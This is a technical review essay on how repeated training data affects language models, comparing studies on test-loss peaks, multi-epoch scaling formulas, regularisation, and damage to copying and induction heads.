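Hernandez and colleagues trained their models before the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which led many researchers to budget about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the Hernandez results under such budgets in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on filtered educational web pages. Their standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, and they also tried a quarter to four times that amount, though not for the biggest models. Repeats made up 10% of the tokens, as in the main runs by Hernandez and colleagues.

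Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that the fixed token budget in the earlier study left the larger models undertrained. That isn't true of the models Hernandez and colleagues trained in that study, because with 100 billion tokens even a model with a billion parameters gets 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla figure. (Chudnovsky and colleagues give the earlier budget as 300 billion tokens in their introduction and as 100 billion, the correct figure, later on.) The criticism applies better to the extrapolation to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

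The peak appeared again in all 25 combinations of model size and training budget. The highest test loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% above the loss of a model trained without repeats, with a median of 3.1%, but only 0.7% to 2.7% above the higher of the curve's two endpoints. Many of the peaks were broad, and in some cases the loss recovered little at high repeat counts. Each point is a single training run, so no individual peak is strong evidence, but a peak in every combination is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also reproduced the peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, which suggests that it is not specific to transformers.

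The rise in loss was considerably smaller than the roughly 10% that Hernandez and colleagues found at 800 million parameters. The two studies differ in model size, training length, data and optimiser settings, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. Training length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the location of the peak barely changed across the sixteenfold range of budgets that Chudnovsky and colleagues tested.

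### Compute-equivalent loss

As with effective model size, a small rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore ask how much computation a model trained without repeats would need to reach the same test loss. They divide that amount by the computation used to train with repeats, and call the result the compute-equivalent gain. Compute-equivalent loss is one minus this gain, so a value of 0.33 means that repetition in effect wasted a third of the computation.

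To convert losses, they fitted a curve to six models trained without repeats. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, then

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 · C^(−0.317)

Even with unlimited computation, the loss would not fall below the constant 2.365. For the 344-million-parameter model, C is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, so the curve gives a loss of 2.93 nats. At the worst repeat count, this model's compute-equivalent loss was 0.33, meaning that repetition raised its test loss as much as losing a third of its computation would. On the curve, two thirds of the computation gives 3.01 nats, a rise of about 0.08 nats, or 2.6%.

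The worst compute-equivalent losses were 0.19, 0.19, 0.21, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.33, from the smallest model to the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues conclude that the damage grows with model size, which is true of the share of compute lost but not of the rise in test loss. The loss curve is steeper for small models, so a value of 0.19 at 34 million parameters corresponds to a rise of about 0.17 nats, twice the rise in the largest model.

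The absolute values are also approximate. The curve has three constants fitted to only six models, and it is off by up to about 0.015 nats. An error of that size would change the figure of 0.33 by about 0.05. The authors say that smaller models are less certain because they lie closer to the floor, but their own curve implies the reverse, with the smallest model about 2.4 nats above the floor and the largest about 0.6.

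Compute-equivalent loss can't be compared directly with the drop in effective model size from the earlier study, which compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but it can be roughly converted. If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, computation grows with the square of model size, so two thirds of the computation is enough to train a model about 0.82 times as large on proportionally less text. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.2, compared with about 2 for Hernandez and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model.

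### Two predictions of the worst repeat count

Chudnovsky and colleagues also fitted a power law to the location of the peak:

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

At 800 million parameters this gives about 66 repeats. Hernandez and colleagues observed the worst result at roughly 100, and with so few repeat counts on their curve, the difference is well within what one would expect. The newer law also falls inside the older band at both ends of the range that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured:

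| Parameters | Band from Hernandez and colleagues | Peak from Chudnovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 250 to 8,700 repeats | 1,400 repeats |
| 344 million | 70 to 2,700 | 150 |
| 800 million | 43 to 1,800 | 66 |
| 175 billion | 2 to 120 | 0.4 |

Both studies are extrapolating in the last row, and their predictions there differ widely. A worst repeat count of 0.4 is impossible, and the newer law falls below one repeat at about 62 billion parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this problem and caution against using the law for exact predictions about very large models.

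I suspect much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams count parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues include embeddings, the weights that represent tokens. Their vocabulary has 151,670 tokens, so embeddings make up most of the small models. The 34-million-parameter model has only 4.9 million non-embedding weights, while the 344-million-parameter model has 169 million. Hernandez and colleagues very probably left embeddings out, because otherwise their 1.5-million-parameter model could have had fewer than 30 weights for each token in its vocabulary.

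If embedding parameters are excluded from model size, a line through Chudnovsky and colleagues' smallest and largest models has an exponent of about −0.62, much closer to the older values of −0.50 and −0.56. The line predicts a peak at about 59 repeats for 800 million parameters and about 2 for 175 billion. The fit is crude because it uses only two points, but the studies may agree better than their published exponents suggest.

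Both studies also find that the most harmful subset grows quickly with model size. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments on the standard budget, it was about 50,000 tokens (a few dozen web pages) for the smallest model and about 4.5 million for the largest. The fitted exponent is 0.93, so the subset grows slightly more slowly than computation, although they describe it as growing faster in their abstract. It still grows much faster than the training text, which increases with the square root of computation when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed.

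### Repeating the whole corpus

Developers who run short of text often repeat all of it, and the usual advice is that a few passes are nearly harmless. This advice comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who found in 2023 that training for up to four epochs, or passes over the data, gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. Their finding is consistent with the damage from repeated subsets, because four repeats is far below the lower edge of the band for an 800-million-parameter model.

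Muennighoff and colleagues described the declining value of repetition as a smaller effective dataset. If a model makes K passes over U unique tokens, then

effective tokens = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(K−1)/R*))]

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the fitted value of R* as about 15.4 in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. At that value, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 are worth 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Under this formula, further repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm.

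In reality it does become harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that the older formula increasingly underestimated the loss as repetition continued. They replaced it with one that counts every repeated token as useful but adds a penalty for overfitting. With L_min for the floor and N for the number of parameters, the simplest version is

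L = L_min + A/N^α + B/(K·U)^β + P · (K − 1) · N/U

The term with B shrinks as the model trains on more tokens, repeated or not. The last term grows with each extra pass, and it grows faster for larger models and smaller datasets. On the runs with more than one epoch, this version explained 95% of the variance in loss, against 58% for the older formula. A version with three more constants explained over 99%, and in that version each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

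The two terms together imply a best number of passes. With Lovelace and colleagues' fitted constants, a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens reaches its lowest loss after about six or seven epochs. The practical advice is to spend additional computation on a larger model once repetition stops paying. The researchers tested this by training the configurations that different formulas recommended for the same data and computation:

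| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as fresh text | 280 million | 12 | 25.3 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 23.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 22.9 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The top and bottom rows differ by about 0.10 nats. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace that recommendation to a baseline that the earlier team had fitted to another group's training runs. Refitting the baseline to the earlier team's own runs reversed the recommendation.

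Larger datasets can also be repeated more times before the benefit fades. Yan and colleagues proved for certain kinds of linear regression that each pass at first helps almost as much as fresh data, and that this phase lasts longer when the dataset is larger. They then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes over datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. They measured how many passes it took for repetition to become only 75% as effective as the same amount of fresh text, and this number grew with the logarithm of the dataset's size. If they used natural logarithms, their formula gives about four passes for the smallest dataset and six for the largest, so ten times as much text adds only about two passes.

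These formulas do not explain the peak for repeated subsets. When a developer repeats the whole corpus, the amount of text to memorise stays the same and each pass adds more training. In the experiments with a fixed share of repeats, the subset shrinks as the repeat count rises, while the total number of tokens stays constant. A penalty applied to the subset alone would keep growing as the subset shrank, so the predicted loss would never recover. Lovelace and colleagues note that their formula does not capture double descent.

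### Reducing the damage

Hernandez and colleagues did not vary regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting), but later studies show that it makes a large difference. One common method is weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the penalty coefficient P fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. In the earlier example of 250 million parameters and 100 million tokens, this raises the best number of epochs from six or seven to between 10 and 13, depending on the version of the formula.

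Strong weight decay raises the loss of models that see their text only once, and it gives a net benefit only when repetition is heavy. Lovelace and colleagues estimated that, with 250 million unique tokens, this net benefit would begin at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At three times that much computation, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

Another approach is to alter the training text so that the model rarely sees exactly the same passage twice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the Chinchilla amount. Without changes to the text, its loss on new text was lowest at epoch 16 and rose from then on. Most alterations lowered the minimum, and several delayed it:

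| Change during training | Lowest loss (nats) | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens behind a mask | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |

A combination of light random replacement, reversed sequences and more distant targets gave the lowest loss, 3.805 nats. Random tokens probably help more than masks because the model has to work out from the context which tokens are wrong. Not every alteration prevented overfitting. When Chen and colleagues rearranged passages so that the model had to fill in the middle, the loss still reached its minimum at epoch 16 and then climbed steeply. They say this method had essentially no benefit, although its minimum of 3.947 nats was 0.07 lower than the baseline's. Their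 baseline used weight decay of only 0.033, so stronger weight decay might achieve part of the same gain.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, studied a case closer to what developers do on purpose, further training an existing language model on a mixture of general text and 0.1 billion tokens of mathematics. With the total fixed at 5 billion tokens, accuracy on mathematics problems improved as they increased the number of times the mathematics text was repeated from 1 to 30. In a longer run, accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply. Repeating a subset can therefore be worthwhile when it covers a skill the developer wants, even at repeat counts that would be risky for a random sample of text.

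They also examined which predictions got worse. The loss stayed near zero throughout on tokens that were easy for the original model to predict, but on the hardest quarter of tokens it fell and then rose again. Their remedy, token dropout, hides some of the easy tokens in the input, and does so more often as training goes on. They report that it delayed the decline and outperformed weight decay and other standard methods on mathematics and coding tasks.

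Wang and colleagues' finding about easy tokens seems to conflict with the damage to copying. A name that has already appeared in a passage is usually easy to predict, but Hernandez and colleagues' models got those predictions wrong. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues began with fully trained models, which would already have had working induction heads, whereas Hernandez and colleagues' models saw the repeated text from the start of training.

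## How badly are copying and induction heads damaged?

Repeated training text damages copying more than it damages prediction in general, and the gap is easiest to see when only a small share of the text is repeated. When repeats made up only 3% of the training tokens, some of Hernandez and colleagues' models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their test loss had hardly changed. The figures below are for the number of repeats that did the most damage in each case.

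| Measure | Fall in effective size with 3% repeats | Shares of repeats at which it fell further than test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | At most a factor of 1.15 | |
| Copying loss | Up to a factor of 3 | All |
| Prefix-matching score | A factor of 1.47 on average, or 2 | Low shares only |
| Loss on Python code | Little beyond the fall on text | Mostly 50% and 90% |

### A small share of repeats

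Effective size fell by a factor of about 3 at several model sizes when measured by copying loss, but never by more than a factor of 1.15 when measured by test loss. On a logarithmic scale, which is the best scale for comparing ratios, the drop measured by copying loss was about eight times as large.

For prefix matching, the paper reports an average over models, but gives inconsistent figures. In two places it gives a 32% reduction in effective size, or a factor of 1.47, while the main text gives a factor of 2. The difference is too large to be rounding. The larger figure may describe the most damaged models, but the paper does not state this. On a logarithmic scale, the two figures are about three and five times the worst case for test loss. On either figure, the heads therefore lost more than the model as a whole, but less than copying did at its worst.

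A threefold fall in effective size does not mean that these models had stopped copying. Test loss limits how much worse they can have become at copying in ordinary text. By the rough power law for test loss, a factor of 1.15 at 800 million parameters corresponds to a rise of about 0.04 nats. In the text that Şahin and colleagues examined, about 32% of tokens complete a pair that already appeared in the context. If the whole rise fell on those tokens and the other predictions stayed the same, the average rise on them would be

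0.04 / 0.32 ≈ 0.12 nats

This means the probability of the correct token falls by about 11%. That is a real loss of accuracy from a small share of repeated text, but copying is far from broken. Converting the result to effective size makes the damage look more dramatic.

### Larger shares of repeats

Copying degraded more than test loss at every share of repeated text, up to 90%, while prefix matching degraded more than test loss only at low shares. Test loss itself gets much worse as the share grows, so prefix matching would have to degrade even further to exceed it. The result at high shares therefore doesn't mean that induction heads recover when there is more repeated text.

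The paper does give one example of such a collapse, in which the effective size of a model with 1.5 million parameters fell to 30,000 measured by test loss, a factor of 50, and to 2,000 measured by prefix matching, a factor of 750. The factor of 50 suggests this model saw a very high share of repeats, so it is probably an exception to the general pattern. The exact factors deserve little weight because they rest on extrapolation.

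At high shares, copying was unusually bad for models with that test loss, but prefix matching was not. Some heads may still have attended to the right token but no longer promoted it, which only a copying score for each head would have detected. The two measures also use different text and are converted to effective size differently, so the method could explain part of the mismatch.

### What further copies do for the loss

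Hernandez and colleagues plotted the loss against the number of copies of the *Harry Potter* paragraph. In a healthy two-layer model, the loss drops from the second copy onwards, but in the two-layer model at the peak of the damage, it stayed flat through ten copies.

This result makes it less likely that the damaged model scored worse than the controls only because it had memorized the famous paragraph less well. A model with only that problem would still improve once its context contained an earlier copy.

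The damage also seems to have gone beyond the induction heads. Even the crude copying of a one-layer model should lower the loss a little once the whole paragraph has appeared, but the damaged two-layer model apparently did not get even this small improvement from the earlier copies.

The result was the same with the 125-character passage, which is only about 30 tokens, so the model's problem is more basic than difficulty with long inputs.

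The flat curve is the paper's most striking result on copying, but it comes from a very small model at the worst repeat count. The larger models with 3% repeats copied less well than they should have, but the calculation above suggests they still copied. Together, the two findings don't show that a small amount of repeated text abolishes copying in large models.

### Which tokens the damaged models got wrong

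Hernandez and colleagues also compared small models trained on repeated text with controls, token by token, on the *Harry Potter* paragraph. The clearest difference between the one-layer models is on the name "Potters". The control gave the correct token a probability of over 97% (a loss of less than 0.03 nats), while the model trained on repeated text gave it less than 4% (more than 3.2 nats).

A one-layer model can only copy "Potters" through a skip-trigram. Repetition therefore damaged a form of copying that does not use induction heads. The larger models also contain heads that copy this way, so a worse copying loss in those models could come from damage to these heads as well as to the induction heads.

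The example also shows that a serious failure to copy can have little effect on average loss. The paragraph has about 366 tokens, assuming four characters per token. A single failure like the one on "Potters" adds a little over 3 nats to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.01 nats. A dozen such failures would raise it by about 0.1 nats, though a reader would notice that the model kept getting the names wrong.

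Among the two-layer models, the control models were better at predicting tokens in both "Dursley" and "unDursleyish". "Dursley" is a case of exact copying, since the name has already appeared in the same form. "unDursleyish" is harder because the word is new, so a model can copy the name in the middle but must predict the ending some other way. If the tokenizer splits the name as it does elsewhere, an induction head that matches only the current token can still predict "urs" after "D" and "ley" after "urs". A head that matches a longer stretch of text has less to match, because "un" did not come before "D" the last time.

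On some tokens, the model trained on repeated text did better than the control. Some exceptions are expected, because a model that copies less is less likely to make copying errors, such as predicting "Dursley" at the first mention of Mrs Potter. The token-level comparison covers only one paragraph and a few tiny models, so it illustrates the kind of error that repetition causes but not how common such errors are.

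### In-context learning in general

Repeated data harmed copying more than in-context learning in general. This is plausible because many uses of context, such as identifying the language or topic, do not require reproducing a passage.

Copying and in-context learning also develop at different times. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text and tested their copying during training. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens, about 18 tokens long on average, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of those sequences. The model had to produce the next six tokens of that sequence. Accuracy was low until about 10 billion training tokens and jumped at around 15 billion. The in-context learning score had already levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion.

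A model can therefore get nearly all of the usual gain from context while still failing at exact copying. This test is much harder than most copying in ordinary text, because the model must pick out the right sequence among 50 without help from meaning or grammar. Easy copying probably contributes to the in-context learning score much earlier. Still, the result shows why a damaged model could score almost normally on a general measure of in-context learning but do badly on a demanding copying test.

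### Performance on Python code

Hernandez and colleagues tested their text-trained models on Python code, which was unlike their training text. The models' effective size fell slightly further on Python than on ordinary text, mostly when repeats made up 50% or 90% of the training tokens. The multipliers were 0.84 and 0.75, respectively. These must reflect only the additional harm on Python, because the general fall in performance at those shares was far larger. The results were noisy, and the researchers averaged over model sizes.

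This is roughly the reverse of the pattern for prefix matching, where the disproportionate harm came at low shares. If damaged induction heads caused most of the extra harm on Python, that harm should have appeared at the same shares as the disproportionate harm to prefix matching. Such a link was plausible because code constantly repeats its variable names, and Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads can work on unfamiliar material as long as patterns from early in a context continue later in it. The mismatch suggests that the extra harm on Python comes largely from something else, such as a loss of general knowledge about code, but the effects are too small and noisy to settle the matter.

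### How much damage survives fine-tuning?

Further training on fresh text removes most of the damage but not all. After fine-tuning on unrepeated Python code, the damaged models still had a smaller effective size than models trained on Python from scratch, by a factor of 1.6. They also did worse than models trained on unique text before Python, which is the better comparison for judging the harm from repetition.

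The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the models' starting point. If they had trained with 50% repeats and lost a factor of 10 in effective size, about a fifth of the damage remained on a logarithmic scale. If they had trained with 90% repeats and lost a factor of 73, about a ninth remained. Both fractions are rough because the starting damage was measured on ordinary text and the remaining damage on Python.

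The figure of 1.6 also describes loss in general, so we can't tell from it whether the induction heads recovered. An experiment by Şahin and colleagues gives some reason to think they could. During otherwise normal training, they reset every attention head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 to random weights. The model formed new induction heads and ended up with more than it would have had without the reset. When the researchers also reset the optimiser's record of recent updates for those heads, training stalled, although prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

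Models thus tend to rebuild induction heads when copying helps predict the training text. But a head that has adapted to memorised text may be harder to repair than one with random weights, and the Python result shows that fresh data doesn't undo all the damage. Measuring copying loss and prefix matching before and after fine-tuning would show how far the heads themselves recover.

### Has anyone repeated the measurements?

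The evidence that heavily repeating a subset of the training data damages induction heads comes from one team and one set of models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published another measurement of copying or prefix matching in language models trained this way.

The closest replication, by Chudnovsky and colleagues, measured only test loss, not copying or attention-head scores. They mention induction heads only when describing the earlier work. Their results can't show whether copying or induction heads were damaged, because the same peak in test loss appeared in their linear regression, which has no attention heads.

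Public models offer an easier but much weaker test. EleutherAI's Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compared the two versions of the 410-million-parameter model in a study of repetitive behaviour. Both fell into the same class, with the ordinary version scoring 0.458 and the deduplicated one 0.427.

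This null result has little bearing on Hernandez and colleagues' finding, for reasons given in the study. The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, but both models were trained on about 300 billion, so the deduplicated model went through its text about 1.45 times, which is another kind of repetition. The duplicates in the ordinary Pile may also be repeated too few or too many times to do serious harm, in which case we would expect no difference between the models. The study did not measure prefix matching in this comparison either.

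The closest later evidence on copying and overfitting comes from music. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained two-layer transformers with about 2.5 million parameters to predict folk tunes. The training set had only 729 tunes (382,000 tokens), so the models had more than six parameters per token and could easily overfit.

Copying is unusually useful in this data because the repeat signs were expanded, so whole sections recur note for note. When the available context grew from 6 to 336 tokens, test loss fell by 71%, and a simple rule that copies from earlier matching passages recovered 94% of this gain. Fathi also found that overwriting the earlier passage a model could have copied from removed the gain, while equally large changes elsewhere in the context did not. This experiment is stronger evidence of copying than a low loss on a famous paragraph because it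 directly changes the source of the copy.

When Fathi trained on the tunes as written, the models overfitted within 24 epochs, and one of three random seeds produced a model that copied much better than the other two. When Fathi instead shifted each training excerpt up or down by a random number of semitones every time the model saw it, the models learned to copy with every seed. The shift makes a tune harder to memorise because its tokens change between epochs. But every note in an excerpt moves by the same amount, so a repeated section still matches its earlier occurrence and copying remains just as useful.

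This result fits the idea that copying suffers when a model can memorise its training data instead. It is only suggestive, because the study used just three seeds and the shift also gives the model more varied data to learn from. Fathi also repeated the entire training set rather than a small part of it. Fathi did not examine the attention heads and describes the link to induction heads as an analogy.

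When Şahin and colleagues suppressed a language model's learning from tokens that repeat within the context, only one of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. This shows that induction heads depend on what the model learns from those repeated tokens. The experiment did not test what happens when whole documents recur across training.

In another experiment, they added a penalty for prefix matching to the training loss. At two strengths of the penalty, the models had lower prefix-matching scores but still learned to continue repeated random sequences. A model can therefore lose some prefix matching and still be able to copy. Hernandez and colleagues found that both prefix matching and copying declined in their models, which makes damaged induction heads a plausible cause of the worse copying, but the lower prefix-matching score alone would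 not have shown that copying got worse.

There is also some evidence that regularisation could protect copying. Lv and colleagues trained one model with 10% attention dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the attention weights during training, and another with a weight decay of 0.1. Both finished with higher copying accuracy than the model without either. With dropout, the sudden improvement came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, although accuracy fluctuated more. None of these models trained on a repeated subset, so the size of the benefit under heavy repetition is unknown.

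## Why would memorising repeated text weaken copying?

Memorising a passage that recurs in training lowers the average training loss, even if every other prediction gets slightly worse. This explains why repetition can make a model worse on new text, and there are plausible explanations for why the damage peaks at intermediate repeat counts. But none of these explanations shows well why copying suffers more than other abilities.

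### The arithmetic of memorising

Hernandez and colleagues make an informal argument with their round figures for an 800-million-parameter model, which has a loss of 2.0 nats on ordinary text. Suppose a tenth of the training tokens are repeats. The model memorises them perfectly, so its loss on them is zero, but on all other text it becomes as bad as a model half its size. Its average training loss is then

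0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is below 2.0, so by the measure that training minimises, the model has improved. Its test loss, however, rises from 2.0 to 2.2.

If a share *f* of the tokens are repeats, memorising them lowers the average training loss as long as the loss on new text stays below 2.0/(1 − *f*). The table compares this threshold with the worst losses that Hernandez and colleagues observed. These losses were converted from effective sizes using the rough power law for an 800-million-parameter model.

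| Share of repeats | Break-even loss on new text | Loss at the worst repeat count |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.06 | At most 2.04 |
| 10% | 2.22 | 2.20 to 2.25 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 20 | 3.6 |

The two columns are close at low shares, but this looks like a coincidence, because they diverge widely at high ones. At a 90% share, memorising would lower the overall training loss even if the model lost all its ability to predict English, because a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary has a loss of only 10.8 nats. The argument explains why training would favour memorising, but it doesn't show that memorising must do this much harm.

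Training still favours avoiding the damage, because a model that memorised the repeats and kept a loss of 2.0 on everything else would have an average loss of 1.80, far better than 1.98. Something must keep the model from reaching that point. The argument also can't explain why 100 repeats of a subset do more harm than 10 or 10,000, because the repeat count doesn't appear in the calculation.

### Does the repeated text fill the model?

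Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the missing constraint is capacity, the amount of information a model can store. The model can't memorise a large subset that appears only a few times, because it has neither the room nor enough exposures. Memorising a tiny subset that appears thousands of times is possible and takes little room. Between these extremes, they suspect that the model can memorise the subset, but only by using "a large fraction of the model's capacity".

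They did not measure this fraction, but later work allows a rough estimate. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random token strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. They enlarged the dataset until the amount of information the models stored levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit precision and 3.83 with 32-bit precision. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

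The other quantity needed is the information in the repeated text. A model that already predicts English with a loss of L nats per token needs only about L/ln 2 further bits per token to reproduce a passage exactly. For the 800-million-parameter model this is 2.9 bits. The worst subset had 100 million tokens, so

100 million × 2.9 = 290 million bits

800 million × 3.6 = 2.9 billion bits

and the subset takes up about 10% of the capacity. The same calculation for the smallest and largest models of Chudnovsky and colleagues gives much lower shares:

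| Parameters | Tokens in the worst subset | Information to store | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 50,000 | 0.35 million bits | 0.3% |
| 344 million | 4.5 million | 19 million bits | 1.5% |
| 800 million | 100 million | 290 million bits | 10% |

Without embeddings, which make up most of Chudnovsky and colleagues' small models, their two shares become about 2% and 3%. None of these shares seems large.

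Memorising the repeated text would also take up too little of the model's capacity to account for the damage. Removing a tenth of an 800-million-parameter model would raise its loss from 2.00 to about 2.03 nats, but the observed loss was at least 2.2. To fill half the model, the repeated text would need about 14 bits of storage per token, nearly the 15.6 bits needed to specify a random token from the vocabulary. The model would therefore have to store the text while making almost no use of the regularities of English to compress it.

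The capacity hypothesis fits smaller models better. At 1,220 repeats, Hernandez and colleagues saw the worst damage in models with 10 to 100 million parameters. The repeated subset then had about 8 million tokens, which would take up roughly a third of the capacity of a 30-million-parameter model. At 122 repeats, the damage began at around 100 million parameters, where the subset would nearly fill the model. This is consistent with the idea that smaller models couldn't memorise it. But the damage was greatest at around a billion parameters, where the subset would take up only about 6% of the model's capacity.

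Under Morris and colleagues' account of double descent, the peak would be elsewhere. In their experiments, test loss was worst when the dataset was about as large as the model's capacity, and it improved once the model could no longer store every example separately. But they varied the size of the whole dataset, so the peak for a repeated subset within a much larger body of text seems to need a different explanation.

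### Storage or speed?

The estimate also depends on which measurement of capacity is used. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that learned random labels. At that rate, the worst subset would take up 46% of the 800-million-parameter model's capacity and 7% of the 344-million-parameter model's.

How much a model memorises also depends on how often it sees the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated that they stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. At 1 bit per parameter, the subset would take up about 36% of the 800-million-parameter model. Mixing the biographies with seven times as much junk text reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 at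 100 exposures, 3 at 300 and 1.3 at 1,000.

A twentyfold reduction can't apply in full to the repeated subset. It would leave the 800-million-parameter model room for only 40 million bits, yet Hernandez and colleagues found that the training loss on the subset was approaching zero at the peak, so the model had stored most of it. Still, Allen-Zhu and Li's result suggests a limit on how fast models learn facts, rather than how many they can store. Their models eventually stored most of the facts, but other text slowed the learning.

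Song and Ye found a related effect when they timed how long their models took to memorise random labels. If *f* is the share of the model's capacity that the data requires, the time was approximately

epochs = 12.07 · e^(11.1 *f*)

The formula gives 15 epochs when the data needs 2% of the model's capacity, 37 at 10% and about 3,100 at 50%. A fixed dataset takes up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity, so larger models memorise it in fewer passes. The most damaging repeat count also falls as language models grow, as expected if the damage starts once the model has had time to memorise the subset. Song and Ye trained their models only on short sequences of symbols, so the formula itself should not be applied to language models.

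Capacity probably helps determine which subsets a model can memorise, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that memorised text displaces everything else.

### The same peak in a linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues show that a much simpler learner, without attention or multiple layers, can produce the peak. In their model, the correct answer is a weighted sum of many inputs, but the learner receives only *m* of them. It fits its weights by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error on the training examples. The training set has *n* unique examples plus *d* further examples, each repeated *r* times.

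The inputs that the learner can't see act like noise. By chance, an example's hidden inputs will push its answer up or down, and the learner partly attributes this to the inputs it can see. With fresh examples these accidents tend to cancel. The copies of a repeated example all share the same accident, so its effect adds up instead. Let C_u and C_d be the matrices of summed products of the visible inputs over the unique examples and over one copy of the repeated ones. As a multiple of the error that the hidden inputs make unavoidable, the expected extra test error is

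tr[(C_u + *r*C_d)⁻¹ (C_u + *r*²C_d) (C_u + *r*C_d)⁻¹]

The factor *r*² is important. If the copies were independent examples, the factor would be *r*, and more data would reduce the error.

For a rough example, take 90 visible inputs, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 rows of repeats. Approximating the formula gives these values:

| Repeat count | Different repeated examples | Extra test error |
|---|---|---|
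| No repeats | None | 0.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9% |

At 10 repeats, the unique examples largely outweigh the accidental features of each repeated example. At 1,000 repeats, the learner fits the one repeated example almost exactly, including its accidental features. Further copies then change almost nothing, and a single example can do only limited harm. The harm is greatest between these extremes, where each repeated example has a strong influence and there are still several of them.

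The peak occurs only if the repeated set shrinks as the number of copies grows, as it did in the language-model experiments. If the set stays fixed, the expected error can only rise as *r* increases, because it is best to weight every distinct example equally. Chudnovsky and colleagues also describe a peak in *r* when *n*, *d* and *m* all stay fixed, but this contradicts their formula.

This model partly resolves the difficulty with capacity. In the example above, the damage is greatest with only 10 repeated examples for 90 adjustable weights, so a repeated subset can do the most harm while using far less than the learner's full capacity.

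The analogy is imperfect. With a fixed share of repeats, the worst repeat count in the regression is roughly *n*/*m*, which falls as the learner gets bigger, as in language models. It should also rise in proportion to the amount of unique data, but in Chudnovsky and colleagues' language models the worst count barely changed when they changed the training budget sixteenfold. More importantly, the regression has no context to copy from and no separate abilities that repetition could damage unequally, so it can help explain why test loss peaks but not why copying suffers most.

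### What singles out induction heads?

An induction head uses weights in two layers but stores no particular text. It adds little to the prediction on a passage the model has memorised, so training could plausibly repurpose those weights to store text.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the pressure to memorise led a skip-trigram head to replace the induction head entirely in the two-layer model whose loss stayed flat over repeated copies of the *Harry Potter* paragraph. This is possible in principle because attention heads can store associations. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without MLPs still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. In an attention-only model, memorised text and induction heads have to share the same few heads. Larger models can also store text in MLPs, so memorisation may compete less with induction there.

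The results don't fit very well with the idea that an ordinary skip-trigram head replaces the induction head, because the damaged model didn't show even the crude copying that many skip-trigrams provide. To match the results, the new head would need to hold skip-trigrams specific to the memorised text, and Hernandez and colleagues do not report looking for these in the weights.

When repeats made up 10% of the training data, the damage in a two-layer model was patchier. At the second "Dursley", the control gave the final "ley" a probability of 92%, and the model trained on repeats gave it 10%. In "unDursleyish", the figures for "ley" were 68% and 0.4%. On a few other repeated names, however, the damaged model did slightly better than the control. If its induction head had disappeared, it would probably have done worse on nearly all of them, unless the weights happened to supply the right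 ending. It seems more likely that the head was weakened or that other heads interfered with it.

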